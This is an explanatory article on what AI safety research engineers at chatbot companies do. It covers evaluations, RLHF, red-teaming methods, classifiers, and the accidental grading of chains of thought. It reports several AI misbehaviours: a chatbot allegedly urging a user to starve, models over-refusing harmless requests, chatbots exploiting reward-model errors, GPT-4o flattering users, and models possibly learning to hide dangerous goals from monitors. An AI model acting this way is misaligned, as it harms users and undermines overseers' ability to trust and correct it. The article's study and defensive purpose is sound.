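# AI safety research engineers at chatbot companies: what the job involves and what it requires

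## The job and the parts of a chatbot it works on

A safety research engineer at a chatbot company runs experiments on how a model can harm people, then uses the results to change the model's training, its testing or the product around it. The model is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and that a company has adapted to act as an assistant or a character. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Character.AI, whose users chat with invented or famous personalities, have all hired for this work. Job titles differ between companies, and the work differs a good deal too.

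Character.AI's October 2025 advertisement for a "Research Engineer, AI Safety & Alignment" describes the job briefly. It reappeared on jobs sites in 2026, and Built In's copy from that June, *Research Engineer, AI Safety & Alignment*, has the full text. The six duties it lists include most of the field's vocabulary.

### The duties, one by one

Character.AI puts evaluation first. An evaluation is a repeatable test that measures how often a model shows a given behaviour. To measure how often a companion character gives dangerous diet advice, an engineer might write 500 opening messages, collect the model's answers, and have a grader (a person or another model) mark each one pass or fail. Twenty failures would be a failure rate of 4%. With only 500 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 6%, so a new version that scores 3% may be no safer than the old one. Determining whether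 the messages resemble what users really write, and whether the grader's marks would match a clinician's, is harder than dealing with this statistical uncertainty.

The next area is alignment research, which the company defines as making models behave in accordance with human values and intentions. It names two branches, value learning and interpretability. Value learning means working out what people want from their choices and reactions instead of writing it all down as rules. Interpretability means studying a model's internal computations to find out why it gave an answer. This part reads more like a frontier laboratory's agenda than an entertainment company's, so applicants may want to ask how much of it the team does. *Research Engineer (Safety and Alignment), Post-Training*, an earlier Character.AI advertisement still available on the careers site Taro, is plainer. Its example projects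 include training models on people's preferences, training classifiers to spot failures and hostile use, and making datasets with annotators and red-teamers.

The third duty is adversarial testing, in which red-teamers try to make the model fail. A tester might ask a character for a crash diet outright, then ask again inside a story, then again after forty friendly messages. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Adversarial testing finds new failures, and a good find usually becomes an evaluation, which counts known failures.

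The engineer must also reduce bias, toxicity and other harmful behaviour. A change that makes a known harm rarer or less damaging is called a mitigation, and Character.AI names two methods, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well. Both methods can make a model refuse harmless requests, which engineers call over-refusal. For example, a model that has learned to avoid starvation advice may start turning away people who ask about a healthy breakfast. A mitigation therefore needs at least two measurements, one of the harm and one of how the model handles similar but harmless requests.

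Engineers also work with product teams to turn research into "practical, scalable solutions". A safety check that adds three seconds to every reply is too slow for a chat app, however accurate it is. In its earlier advertisement, Character.AI told applicants that they would deploy their changes directly to the product and work closely with the policy, research and data teams. The sixth duty is to follow the research literature and contribute papers and talks.

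Companies hire research scientists mainly to choose research questions and produce findings. Software engineers build and maintain systems that other people rely on. In OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* job, those systems are platforms that measure risk and enforce safeguards in the live product. The safety research engineer's job falls between these two and overlaps with both. In its posting for *Researcher, Trustworthy AI*, OpenAI seeks "research scientists/engineers" as if they were one job, and Anthropic tells applicants for a research engineer job in alignment that they could describe themselves as "both a scientist and an engineer". Some companies give everyone in these jobs the title "member of technical staff".

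### One harmful request, stage by stage

A chatbot is made up of several components that run in sequence, and a safety research engineer can work on any of them. Kentucky's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that in 2025 a Character.AI chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and advised them to starve themselves, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*. A similar, hypothetical user can illustrate the engineer's work on each component. This user tells a companion character that they hate their body and asks how to lose a great deal of weight in two weeks.

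The model's part in the answer begins long before the conversation, in pretraining, when it learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Training lowers the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it), which is large when the model gave a low probability to the actual next token. This formula doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. If the text includes forums where people encourage each other to starve, a model that predicts well learns to produce similar encouragement. An engineer can filter out such pages, but a model that has never seen them may be worse at recognising a user with an eating disorder.

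Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and RLHF, turns the predictor into an assistant or a character. At this stage the engineer has the most influence over what the reply says. For the user above, the engineer would add conversations in which the character stays kind, declines to help with the crash diet and suggests talking to someone who can help. The reward model also has to score those answers higher, or RLHF will train the behavior back out. Users of companionship apps dislike a character that suddenly talks like a leaflet, so the engineer there looks for a reply that is safe and still in role.

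The company places a system prompt before the user's messages, with standing instructions that set the model's role and rules. An engineer can add a rule about dieting and self-harm there without retraining the model, but this gives only weak control over what the model does. If the character's description calls for cruelty, it conflicts with the rule, and the model may follow the description instead. The model may also stop following the rule when a conversation gets very long.

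A classifier is a model, separate from the chatbot, that reads the user's message or the draft reply and estimates the probability that it is harmful. If the probability is above a threshold chosen by the engineer, the system blocks the text or shows something else, such as a helpline. Suppose 1,000 out of a million messages are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 900 harmful messages and flags 9,990 harmless ones, about eleven for every harmful one it catches. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless messages but lets more harmful ones through. A better classifier reduces both kinds of error, so engineers put a lot of effort into its training data.

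Monitoring after release means counting what the classifiers flag, sampling conversations and reading complaints. The Kentucky filing cites one such complaint, a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive and urged them to jump off a bridge. A safety research engineer would want to reproduce that conversation, find out which stage failed to stop it, and write an evaluation to catch the fault if it recurs in the next version. OpenAI lists a similar duty for its trustworthy AI researchers, who turn findings from outside the company into robust evaluations.

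Safety work gets harder when a model is sold through an API (an interface for outside developers), because another company's app then sits between the model and the user. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, API Safety* describes a team that builds systems through which developers can share how they use a model, understand safety events and apply safeguards that suit their own application. The same question about dieting means something different in a clinic's software than in a companion app, and the developer knows which kind of app it is.

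The stages differ most in speed. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates, because companies do not publish a timetable and the times depend heavily on the size of the model.

| Stage | What the engineer can change | Time until it reaches users | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The texts the model learns from | Months, with the next base model | A whole new training run |
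| Post-training | Example conversations, preference data, the reward model | Days to weeks | Computing time and a fresh round of evaluations |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Minutes to hours | Slightly more text to process at every reply |
| Classifier | The threshold, or the classifier itself | Minutes for a threshold, days or weeks for a new classifier | A second model running on every message |
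| Monitoring | What the company samples, counts and reads | After someone has already met the harm | Staff time, and users' privacy |

In an emergency, an engineer changes the system prompt or the threshold first and starts on the training data the same day, because the quick fixes miss more cases. The privacy entry in the table also reflects a practical risk. UNIAN's *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of American press reports, describes how the stored chats of more than 21 million Character.AI users, over two million of them minors, came up for sale when the company went bankrupt.

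### Who trains the model

Which of these parts an engineer can change depends on the employer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models, the most capable of their day, from pretraining onwards. Their safety engineers can in principle work on every stage, and they also have to consider dangers that come from the models' capabilities themselves. Anthropic's alignment job advertisement is for exploratory research on the risks of powerful future systems. Companies that make entertainment or companionship products mostly adapt existing models, and their worst cases resemble the one in the Kentucky complaint.

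Character.AI at first pretrained its own models but later turned to models built by others. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, came from Google, which rehired them and licensed the company's technology in 2024. That August, Character.AI announced "greater use of third-party LLMs [large language models] alongside our own", in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The company explained that many more pretrained models had become available and that it could now put more into post-training. Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, told *WIRED* in 2025 that the company had given up its founders' aspirations and relied more than ever on open-source models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. By June 2026 its post-training team was adapting Mistral and Qwen, also open models, to role-play.

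Character.AI had apparently stopped pretraining by 2025 but was still doing its own post-training a year later. BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?* calls it a "wrapper" company that relied completely on models it paid to use, which understates the company's own post-training work.

After this change, the safety engineer can no longer decide what the base model read and has to test it to find out what another firm's choices left in it. The company can also switch to a different base model, so comparing the candidates for safety becomes another way to make the chatbot safer, though the engineer has to repeat the evaluations after every switch. Costs constrain the other stages. BetaKit reports monthly operating expenses of $18.5 million in 2025, mostly for computing, and revenue of $2.8 million in December of that year. Running a classifier on every message adds to computing costs,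 which are such a company's largest expense.

The team may close before the job advertisement is taken down. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and warned that it would wind the platform down if no buyer wanted to run it (CNA, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, 2026). Disney, the bidder for part of its intellectual property, hired Anand and offered jobs to nearly 70 former employees, according to UNIAN.

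### What a job advertisement can prove

A job advertisement is good evidence of what an employer wanted applicants to believe about a job on a certain date. It lists the skills the employer thought worth naming and, where law or custom requires it, a pay range. It doesn't show how the hours divide between the six duties, whether the company hired anyone, or whether a product manager ever acted on a finding. The lines on clean code, GPUs (the processors that train and run models) and data pipelines appear word for word in both of Character.AI's safety advertisements, so they probably come from a template and reveal little about safety work in particular.

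Copies of job ads on jobs sites add their own errors. MisuJob's *Research Engineer, AI Safety & Alignment* (2025) listed the Character.AI job as archived and closed by early May 2026. Built In's copy showed it as reposted later that month, *Research Engineer, AI Safety & Alignment* on Built In's San Francisco site showed it as reposted again in mid-June, and Character.AI was still listing it in July. This looks like one vacancy that stayed open, or one page that nobody took down, but counting the reposts would give several jobs. Built In also lists Character.AI as having 30 employees, which is hard to reconcile with Disney's offers to nearly 70 people.

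Other kinds of evidence give a more direct view of the work. A system card, the report on testing and safety that a company publishes with a model, lists the evaluations the company ran and their results, though the company chooses what to include. Incident reports explain how a safeguard failed in practice, and they exist only for failures that somebody noticed and decided to write up. First-hand accounts and interviews are the best sources on what the job is like day to day, including the dull parts. They come from few people, often ones who are recruiting for their team or have just left it.

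Court filings can reveal internal documents that companies would not release voluntarily, but they present only one side's case. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI exposed children to its product without any safety measures. The company was advertising for safety engineers in the same year as the chats in the complaint. Those ads show that it intended to hire, but they are not evidence that a safeguard was working when a user needed one. Reuters points out that the circumstances of those chats are unclear.

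## From 2017: training models on human feedback to remove harmful behaviour

RLHF, one of the two methods that Character.AI names for reducing harm, began in 2017 with simulated robots. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to repeat the ones that earn more reward. Someone usually has to write a formula for that reward, which is difficult when the goal is a clean backflip or a kind reply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's choices instead of a formula.

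### From robots to assistants

Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. A second network, the forerunner of today's reward models, learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on its predictions. For tricks that had no scoring formula, the researchers compared the clips themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 of these comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour.

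Christiano and colleagues had to build three processes that ran at the same time. One produced clips, another sent pairs of clips to people to compare, and the third kept refitting the reward network. People had to keep making comparisons during training. When all the comparisons were gathered at the start, training on Pong sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never scored, which led to endless rallies. The team estimated that an Atari run cost more in labour ($36 at the US minimum wage) than in computing (about $25).

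Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. People picked the best of four continuations of a story, or the best of four summaries. For a cheerful or vivid style, 5,000 choices were enough, and people preferred the retrained model's text 86% of the time. Summaries took 60,000 choices and went wrong, because the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. They suspected that some labellers looked for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

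The software for this was much harder to run than the software for the robot experiment. It kept at least 1,000 questions waiting with a labelling company, paused training whenever the answers fell behind, and retrained the reward model 19 times. A bug in any part stopped everything, and the team often noticed bad labelling only after a run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, completing one round of labels, one reward model and one round of training before starting the next batch.

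OpenAI turned the method into a product with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors after a screening test (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The training data covered about 13,000 prompts with example answers to imitate, 33,000 with ranked answers, and 31,000 without labels for reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's own users, so much of the engineering was data handling. The team removed near-duplicates, capped each user at 200 prompts, filtered out personal information and made sure no user appeared in both the training and test sets. Labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt. When the engineers shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it memorised the examples and predicted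 new ones badly). Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together fixed this.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The safety gains were more modest. When a task supplied the text to work from, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic outputs fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked the model to be respectful, but two tests of bias showed no significant improvement. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful.

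Anthropic trained for harmlessness directly. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues built a chat page that showed workers two replies at every turn. Workers asking for help chose the more helpful reply, while those trying to provoke the model chose the more harmful reply. They made 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmfulness with the first model. Later, for about five weeks, the team retrained the reward models and the assistant roughly weekly on fresh comparisons, a method close to the batches Ziegler and colleagues had proposed.

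The labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. In an early phase, about 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, so it mostly reflected the preferences of a fairly small group.

### How RLHF works

A typical training run starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. For each prompt in a set, people then compare the model's answers with one another, because comparisons work better than scores out of ten. When Ziegler and colleagues tried scores, two good labellers often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

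The next step is to fit the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make its loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

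Suppose a user asks a companion character for a crash diet. Answer A kindly declines and suggests talking to someone, answer B sets out a starvation plan, and the labeller prefers A. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. The update will be small because the model already scored A higher. If the labeller had preferred B, the probability of that choice would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and the scores would have moved further. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

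The chatbot then trains on the reward model's scores. The quantity that this training maximises is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from where it started. If an answer has become eight times as likely as it was, the logarithm is 2.08. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.21, which brings a score of 1.2 down to 0.99.

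Without this penalty, training can produce strings that the reward model scores highly but no person would write. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it from a test of cheerful writing, the output included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They also showed that, with the penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β), so the result depends heavily on β. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, perfect training at β = 1 makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, even if the reward model has the order wrong.

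Bai and colleagues measured when such mistakes start to matter. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained the chatbot against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting that model's errors. Bai and colleagues set their penalty very low, at 0.001, and thought it might be unnecessary. They relied more on fresh comparisons, which corrected the reward model in the range of scores the chatbot had newly reached. Approval from real users can also mislead training, as it did in 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter people.

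### Why models learn to refuse too much

At one stage of Anthropic's project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. A model can score very well on hostile prompts by recognising them and replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being useful. The workers who attacked the model also chose the worse reply at each turn, so the conversations got steadily worse. The data contained many examples of what to avoid but few skilful replies to harmful requests. During training, the harmlessness score reached the top of the range in the human data while the helpfulness score could still rise.

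The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and recommended that others ask workers to choose the best reply, even in hostile conversations. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other. A model trained on both could learn both, and larger models did this better than small ones.

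### One mitigation from start to finish

The crash-diet case can show what this means for an engineer's work. The numbers below are invented.

The engineer first defines the behaviour narrowly enough that two strangers would apply the definition in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because the answer depended on guesses about how someone would use the output. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether the output gave harmful advice or contained violent content. For the diet case, the definition might be that the character recommends eating below a stated medical minimum, praises fasting as a way to lose weight, or encourages the user to hide it. Clinicians should check the wording.

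For training data, the engineer then needs risky conversations, including ones that turn risky only after forty messages. Each needs a good reply, plus pairs of better and worse replies for the reward model. The engineer also needs about as many harmless conversations that resemble the risky ones, such as one with a runner planning meals before a race, or with someone in recovery who wants to talk about their week. The engineer keeps 500 messages of each kind out of training.

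The engineer retrains the model and compares versions on the held-back messages and on a general test of ability.

| Version | Dangerous advice, out of 500 risky messages | Refusals, out of 500 harmless messages | General ability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 (4%) | 10 (2%) | 80% |
| Trained on risky conversations only | 4 (0.8%) | 60 (12%) | 80% |
| Trained on both kinds | 6 (1.2%) | 14 (2.8%) | 79% |

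The engineer should take the third version forward. The second has the fewest failures, but it turns away one harmless user in eight. The third's two extra failures are well within chance, whereas the fall from 60 refusals to 14 is far too large to be luck. The engineer should still read all six failures, because if they all use the same trick, that would suggest a gap in the data.

The last column covers lost ability, which researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their model worse at some tests of reading comprehension and at translating French into English. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-word training into the reinforcement learning. In Bai and colleagues' tests, small models lost ability across many tasks, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. An engineer who tests a mitigation on a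 small, cheap model may therefore see a loss of ability that the full-sized model won't have.

To ship the change, the engineer usually has to add the new data to the training mix for the company's next release, because a separate anti-diet model would be of little use. Employers list this step in job adverts. OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* role includes putting new methods into the company's "core model training" and enforcing nuanced safety policies without making the model less helpful or capable. Anthropic advertises for a *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* to build evaluations and work with other teams to get improvements into production models. After release, the 500 risky and 500 harmless messages stay in the test suite to catch any later change that undoes the fix.

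### What has joined human comparisons

Human comparisons are slow to collect and hard to revise. If a company changes its policy on diet advice, thousands of old labels still reflect the old one. Three newer techniques let engineers write the policy down or grade answers more finely, and companies combine them with RLHF.

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in 2022, describes a way to train a harmless assistant using written principles, without people labelling harmful answers. The method starts with a model that has had RLHF for helpfulness only and therefore goes along with many bad requests. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers become training examples. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels. The rest of the procedure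 is ordinary RLHF.

If the policy changes, the engineer edits a sentence and generates the data again. But the judging model's blind spots pass into thousands of examples before anyone has read them, so engineers still check samples by hand. Work at Anthropic has apparently shifted in this direction. Its fine-tuning job advertisement from about the end of 2025 includes synthetic data (text that models write for training other models) in the first duty, and lists RLHF, constitutional AI and reward modelling near the end as techniques that strong candidates may know.

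Another technique teaches a model to reason about the policy before it answers. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. Engineers build training examples in which the model uses its chain of thought to identify the relevant rule and apply it to the case, then remove the rules from the prompt so that the model has to recall them. For the dieting user, the model might write that the policy forbids extreme calorie targets but allows general information about nutrition. This reasoning helps with requests that only sound dangerous, a common source of over-refusal. But it makes every reply take longer to compute, and a model can recite a rule correctly and still misapply it.

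Older training often sorted requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The newer approach, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5 in 2025 under the name "safe completions", grades the content of the answer, so a safe partial answer can score higher than a refusal. A simple version multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The starvation plan might get 1 × 0 = 0, a flat refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and an answer that explains why rapid weight loss is dangerous and what a doctor could offer 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Refusing no longer gets the top score, which removes the shortcut that Anthropic's models had learned. Bai and colleagues had wanted something similar in 2022, a "hostage negotiator" model that explains what is wrong with a request and perhaps talks the person out of it.

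All of these methods still need someone to specify a reward or a filter, and most now use a model as the grader. Engineers have to check exactly what input that grader receives and how its score is used.

### Two errors in the pipeline

Ziegler and colleagues reported the first error in their 2019 paper. While reorganising code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce nonsense, because reversing the whole formula gives −r + β log(π/π₀), which rewards the model for moving away from ordinary language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the divergence term, cancelling the first reversal for that term and leaving −r − β log(π/π₀). Training therefore pushed the model towards fluent English with the lowest possible score.

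The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out when the run had finished. They suggested something like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the line, so that a labeller could have halted the run. An automatic check could also have caught it. Before training starts, the code scores one cheerful continuation and one obscene one, and stops if the obscene one earns more. (The loss formula in the paper happens to lack its minus sign too. Code that minimised it as written would train a reward model to favour the answers people had rejected.)

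The second error, grading models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, left no visible trace in the output. OpenAI's staff read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, since models often write down what they are about to do. If a grader sees that text and lowers the score for a bad intention, training may remove the statement but not the intention. OpenAI therefore had a policy against grading chains of thought. In 2026 it built an automated system to detect violations and found that graders had seen the chains of thought in some past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of the Instant and mini models, but not GPT-5.5. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reported no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

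OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence that this did little harm. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of the readability of the models' intentions stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the chain of thought. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties OpenAI tested did not change.

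Redwood's reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that the news had caused him. He was still somewhat worried because the evidence would miss a rare behaviour. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, this would happen in about 15 of every million attempts. That is too few to change an average noticeably, but it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, given how much reinforcement learning a frontier model gets. He put the chance that training had suppressed such admissions at roughly 3%. Outsiders can't determine whether it did, because the amount of training is a commercial secret.

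Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. The reviewer says it affected 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's earlier post about those errors, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding them. Redwood also noted that Anthropic's case for its models' safety didn't rely much on readable chains of thought, so the company had less reason to protect them.

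### One set of weights, a hundred requirements

Even a correctly coded safety change may not be fit to release, because it can affect other things the model has to do. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, explained this in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) Google has to produce one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and run it on one system for everybody. The model has to meet what Shah guessed were about 100 requirements, including following instructions, behaving safely, working in many languages and running fast. A change meant to improve one of them will, he said, have "random downstream knock-on effects" on others.

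The published experiments partly support Shah. InstructGPT became worse at French translation after training unrelated to French, and Anthropic's models started recommending therapy to people who were mildly annoyed. But Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF barely lowered large models' scores on standard tests. Both can be true, because an average over seven public tests is weak evidence of whether a product meets a hundred requirements. Shah is a manager explaining why his own company makes safety changes slowly, and he offered no measurements, but he has been close to many more attempted changes than any outside researcher.

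Shah said filters outside the model are easier to update. Engineers can aim a classifier at a single problem, and changing it doesn't alter how the model writes Portuguese or computer code. He added that a filter cannot solve everything. It can stop a starvation plan from reaching the user, but getting the character to respond well to someone who hates their body takes training.

Shah said that two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to the pretraining text so that models could help with that research. By late 2025, opinion had shifted towards filtering it out, partly because it contains many descriptions of malicious AI that a model might imitate, and partly because it explains the safeguards that a misaligned model would try to evade.

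Shah said a company can make only a few safety changes at a time because so many requirements interact. He advised anyone proposing a change to set out exactly what the company should do and why the change won't hurt the other requirements. His team already had plenty of ideas, but over the previous year or two it had come to need more people who would take an obvious improvement, check it against everything else the model has to do, and get it into Gemini.

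## From 2022: attacking the model before others do

A safety change can meet every other product requirement and still fail when someone tries to defeat it. Engineers use adversarial testing to look for these failures before attackers find them. In 2022, Anthropic described paying people to attack its models, and DeepMind described using a language model as the attacker.

### Paid attackers and automated ones

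*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. In each attack, a worker picked a topic and chatted with an assistant, usually for one to four turns, trying to make it say something harmful. The worker chose the worse of two replies at each turn, as in Bai and colleagues' project, so every attack also produced training data for a reward model. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour.

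The team tested models of three sizes, with and without protection. Among models trained with RLHF, the larger ones were harder to attack. The hardest system to attack at every size wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that a reward model scored as least harmful, but it often stayed harmless by giving evasive replies. Showing the model 14 example conversations of good behaviour made almost no difference. The same examples had looked effective in Anthropic's earlier tests, which used a fixed list of prompts, and the team suspected that those prompts were less hostile than a live attacker's.

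Paying people this way had drawbacks. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some repeatedly filled in a template to earn more per hour. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked; their agreement scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's staff found in informal tests that role-play attacks worked, but the published data included none. The team also could not tell whether a crowdworker who obtained weapons instructions knew enough chemistry to judge them.

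*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper from some months earlier, used one model to write questions, collected a chatbot's answers and had a classifier pick out the offensive ones. Half a million questions, all generated from a one-line prompt, drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for drawing offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but it did this by repeatedly exploiting one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

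That run used the weakest of the three KL penalties the team tried. As in RLHF, the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which here stops it from settling on one successful question. A weak penalty gives a high success rate but little variety. Engineers need variety to discover problems and a high success rate to study one problem closely, so they run both kinds of attack. Automated attacks are also good at finding innocent questions that get offensive replies. Only 2.3% of the questions from the simplest method were offensive, compared with 36% in an earlier set written by paid people. The weakness of automated attacks is the classifier, because any harm it misses goes uncounted.

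By 2026, building attack tools was part of the job. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertisement lists tasks such as building tools to test new jailbreaks written by models, and training models to subvert the company's own safety techniques. OpenAI asks for experience with adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks so that it learns to resist them.

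Companies also bring in outsiders, partly for expertise that crowdworkers lack. In September 2025 CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given American and British government researchers access to their models, classifiers and training data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its role as an ongoing voluntary collaboration. In a bounty programme, a company pays outsiders for the failures they find rather than for their time.

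### From one failure to a fix

An engineer uses these attacks to make the model safer in a repeated cycle. If an automated run against a companion character produces 600 replies that a grader marks as dangerous diet advice, the engineer first reads a sample to remove the grader's mistakes. The engineer then groups the rest, because 600 replies may come from only a dozen distinct weaknesses. Perez and colleagues converted each successful question into numbers based on its words, then used an algorithm to sort the questions into 100 clusters.

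A cluster may be large only because the attacking model tends to generate similar questions, as with the ones that shared a word, so the biggest cluster isn't always the most urgent. Perez and colleagues advised looking at small clusters too, because a failure that is rare in testing may be common among real users.

The engineer then measures how often attacks on the chosen weakness succeed by generating 300 new variations and running each several times, because a model's replies vary. Suppose 18% of attempts succeed. The engineer uses 200 of the variations to develop a fix and keeps the other 100 for testing it. If the success rate falls to 1% on the first group but only to 11% on the second, the model has mostly learned to recognise the wording. This happens in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model was fine-tuned on successful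 attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

Once a fix works on both groups, the engineer saves the original attack as a regression test, a check run before every later release to see whether an old fault has returned. The test must include the whole conversation, the system prompt and the model's settings. The engineer also has to run it several times, because a single pass is weak evidence of a fix. If an attack works 18% of the time, an unfixed model would pass one run 82% of the time, but would pass 20 in a row only about 2% of the time (0.82²⁰).

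The last step is to check for over-refusal, as in the earlier crash-diet example, with harmless requests that resemble the attack.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented fix is a pair of filters outside the model. Sharma and colleagues wanted the filters to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most dangerous questions in a field. The field in this case was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

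The process starts with a written constitution that lists categories of forbidden content, such as how to buy restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry. A model without harmlessness training writes questions and answers for every category. Software then translates them, rewords them and puts them into the style of known jailbreaks. The team adds model-written attacks and a large pool of harmless text, then trains two classifiers on the result.

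The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the answer as the chatbot writes it and estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops there. Users therefore don't have to wait for a filter to check the finished answer.

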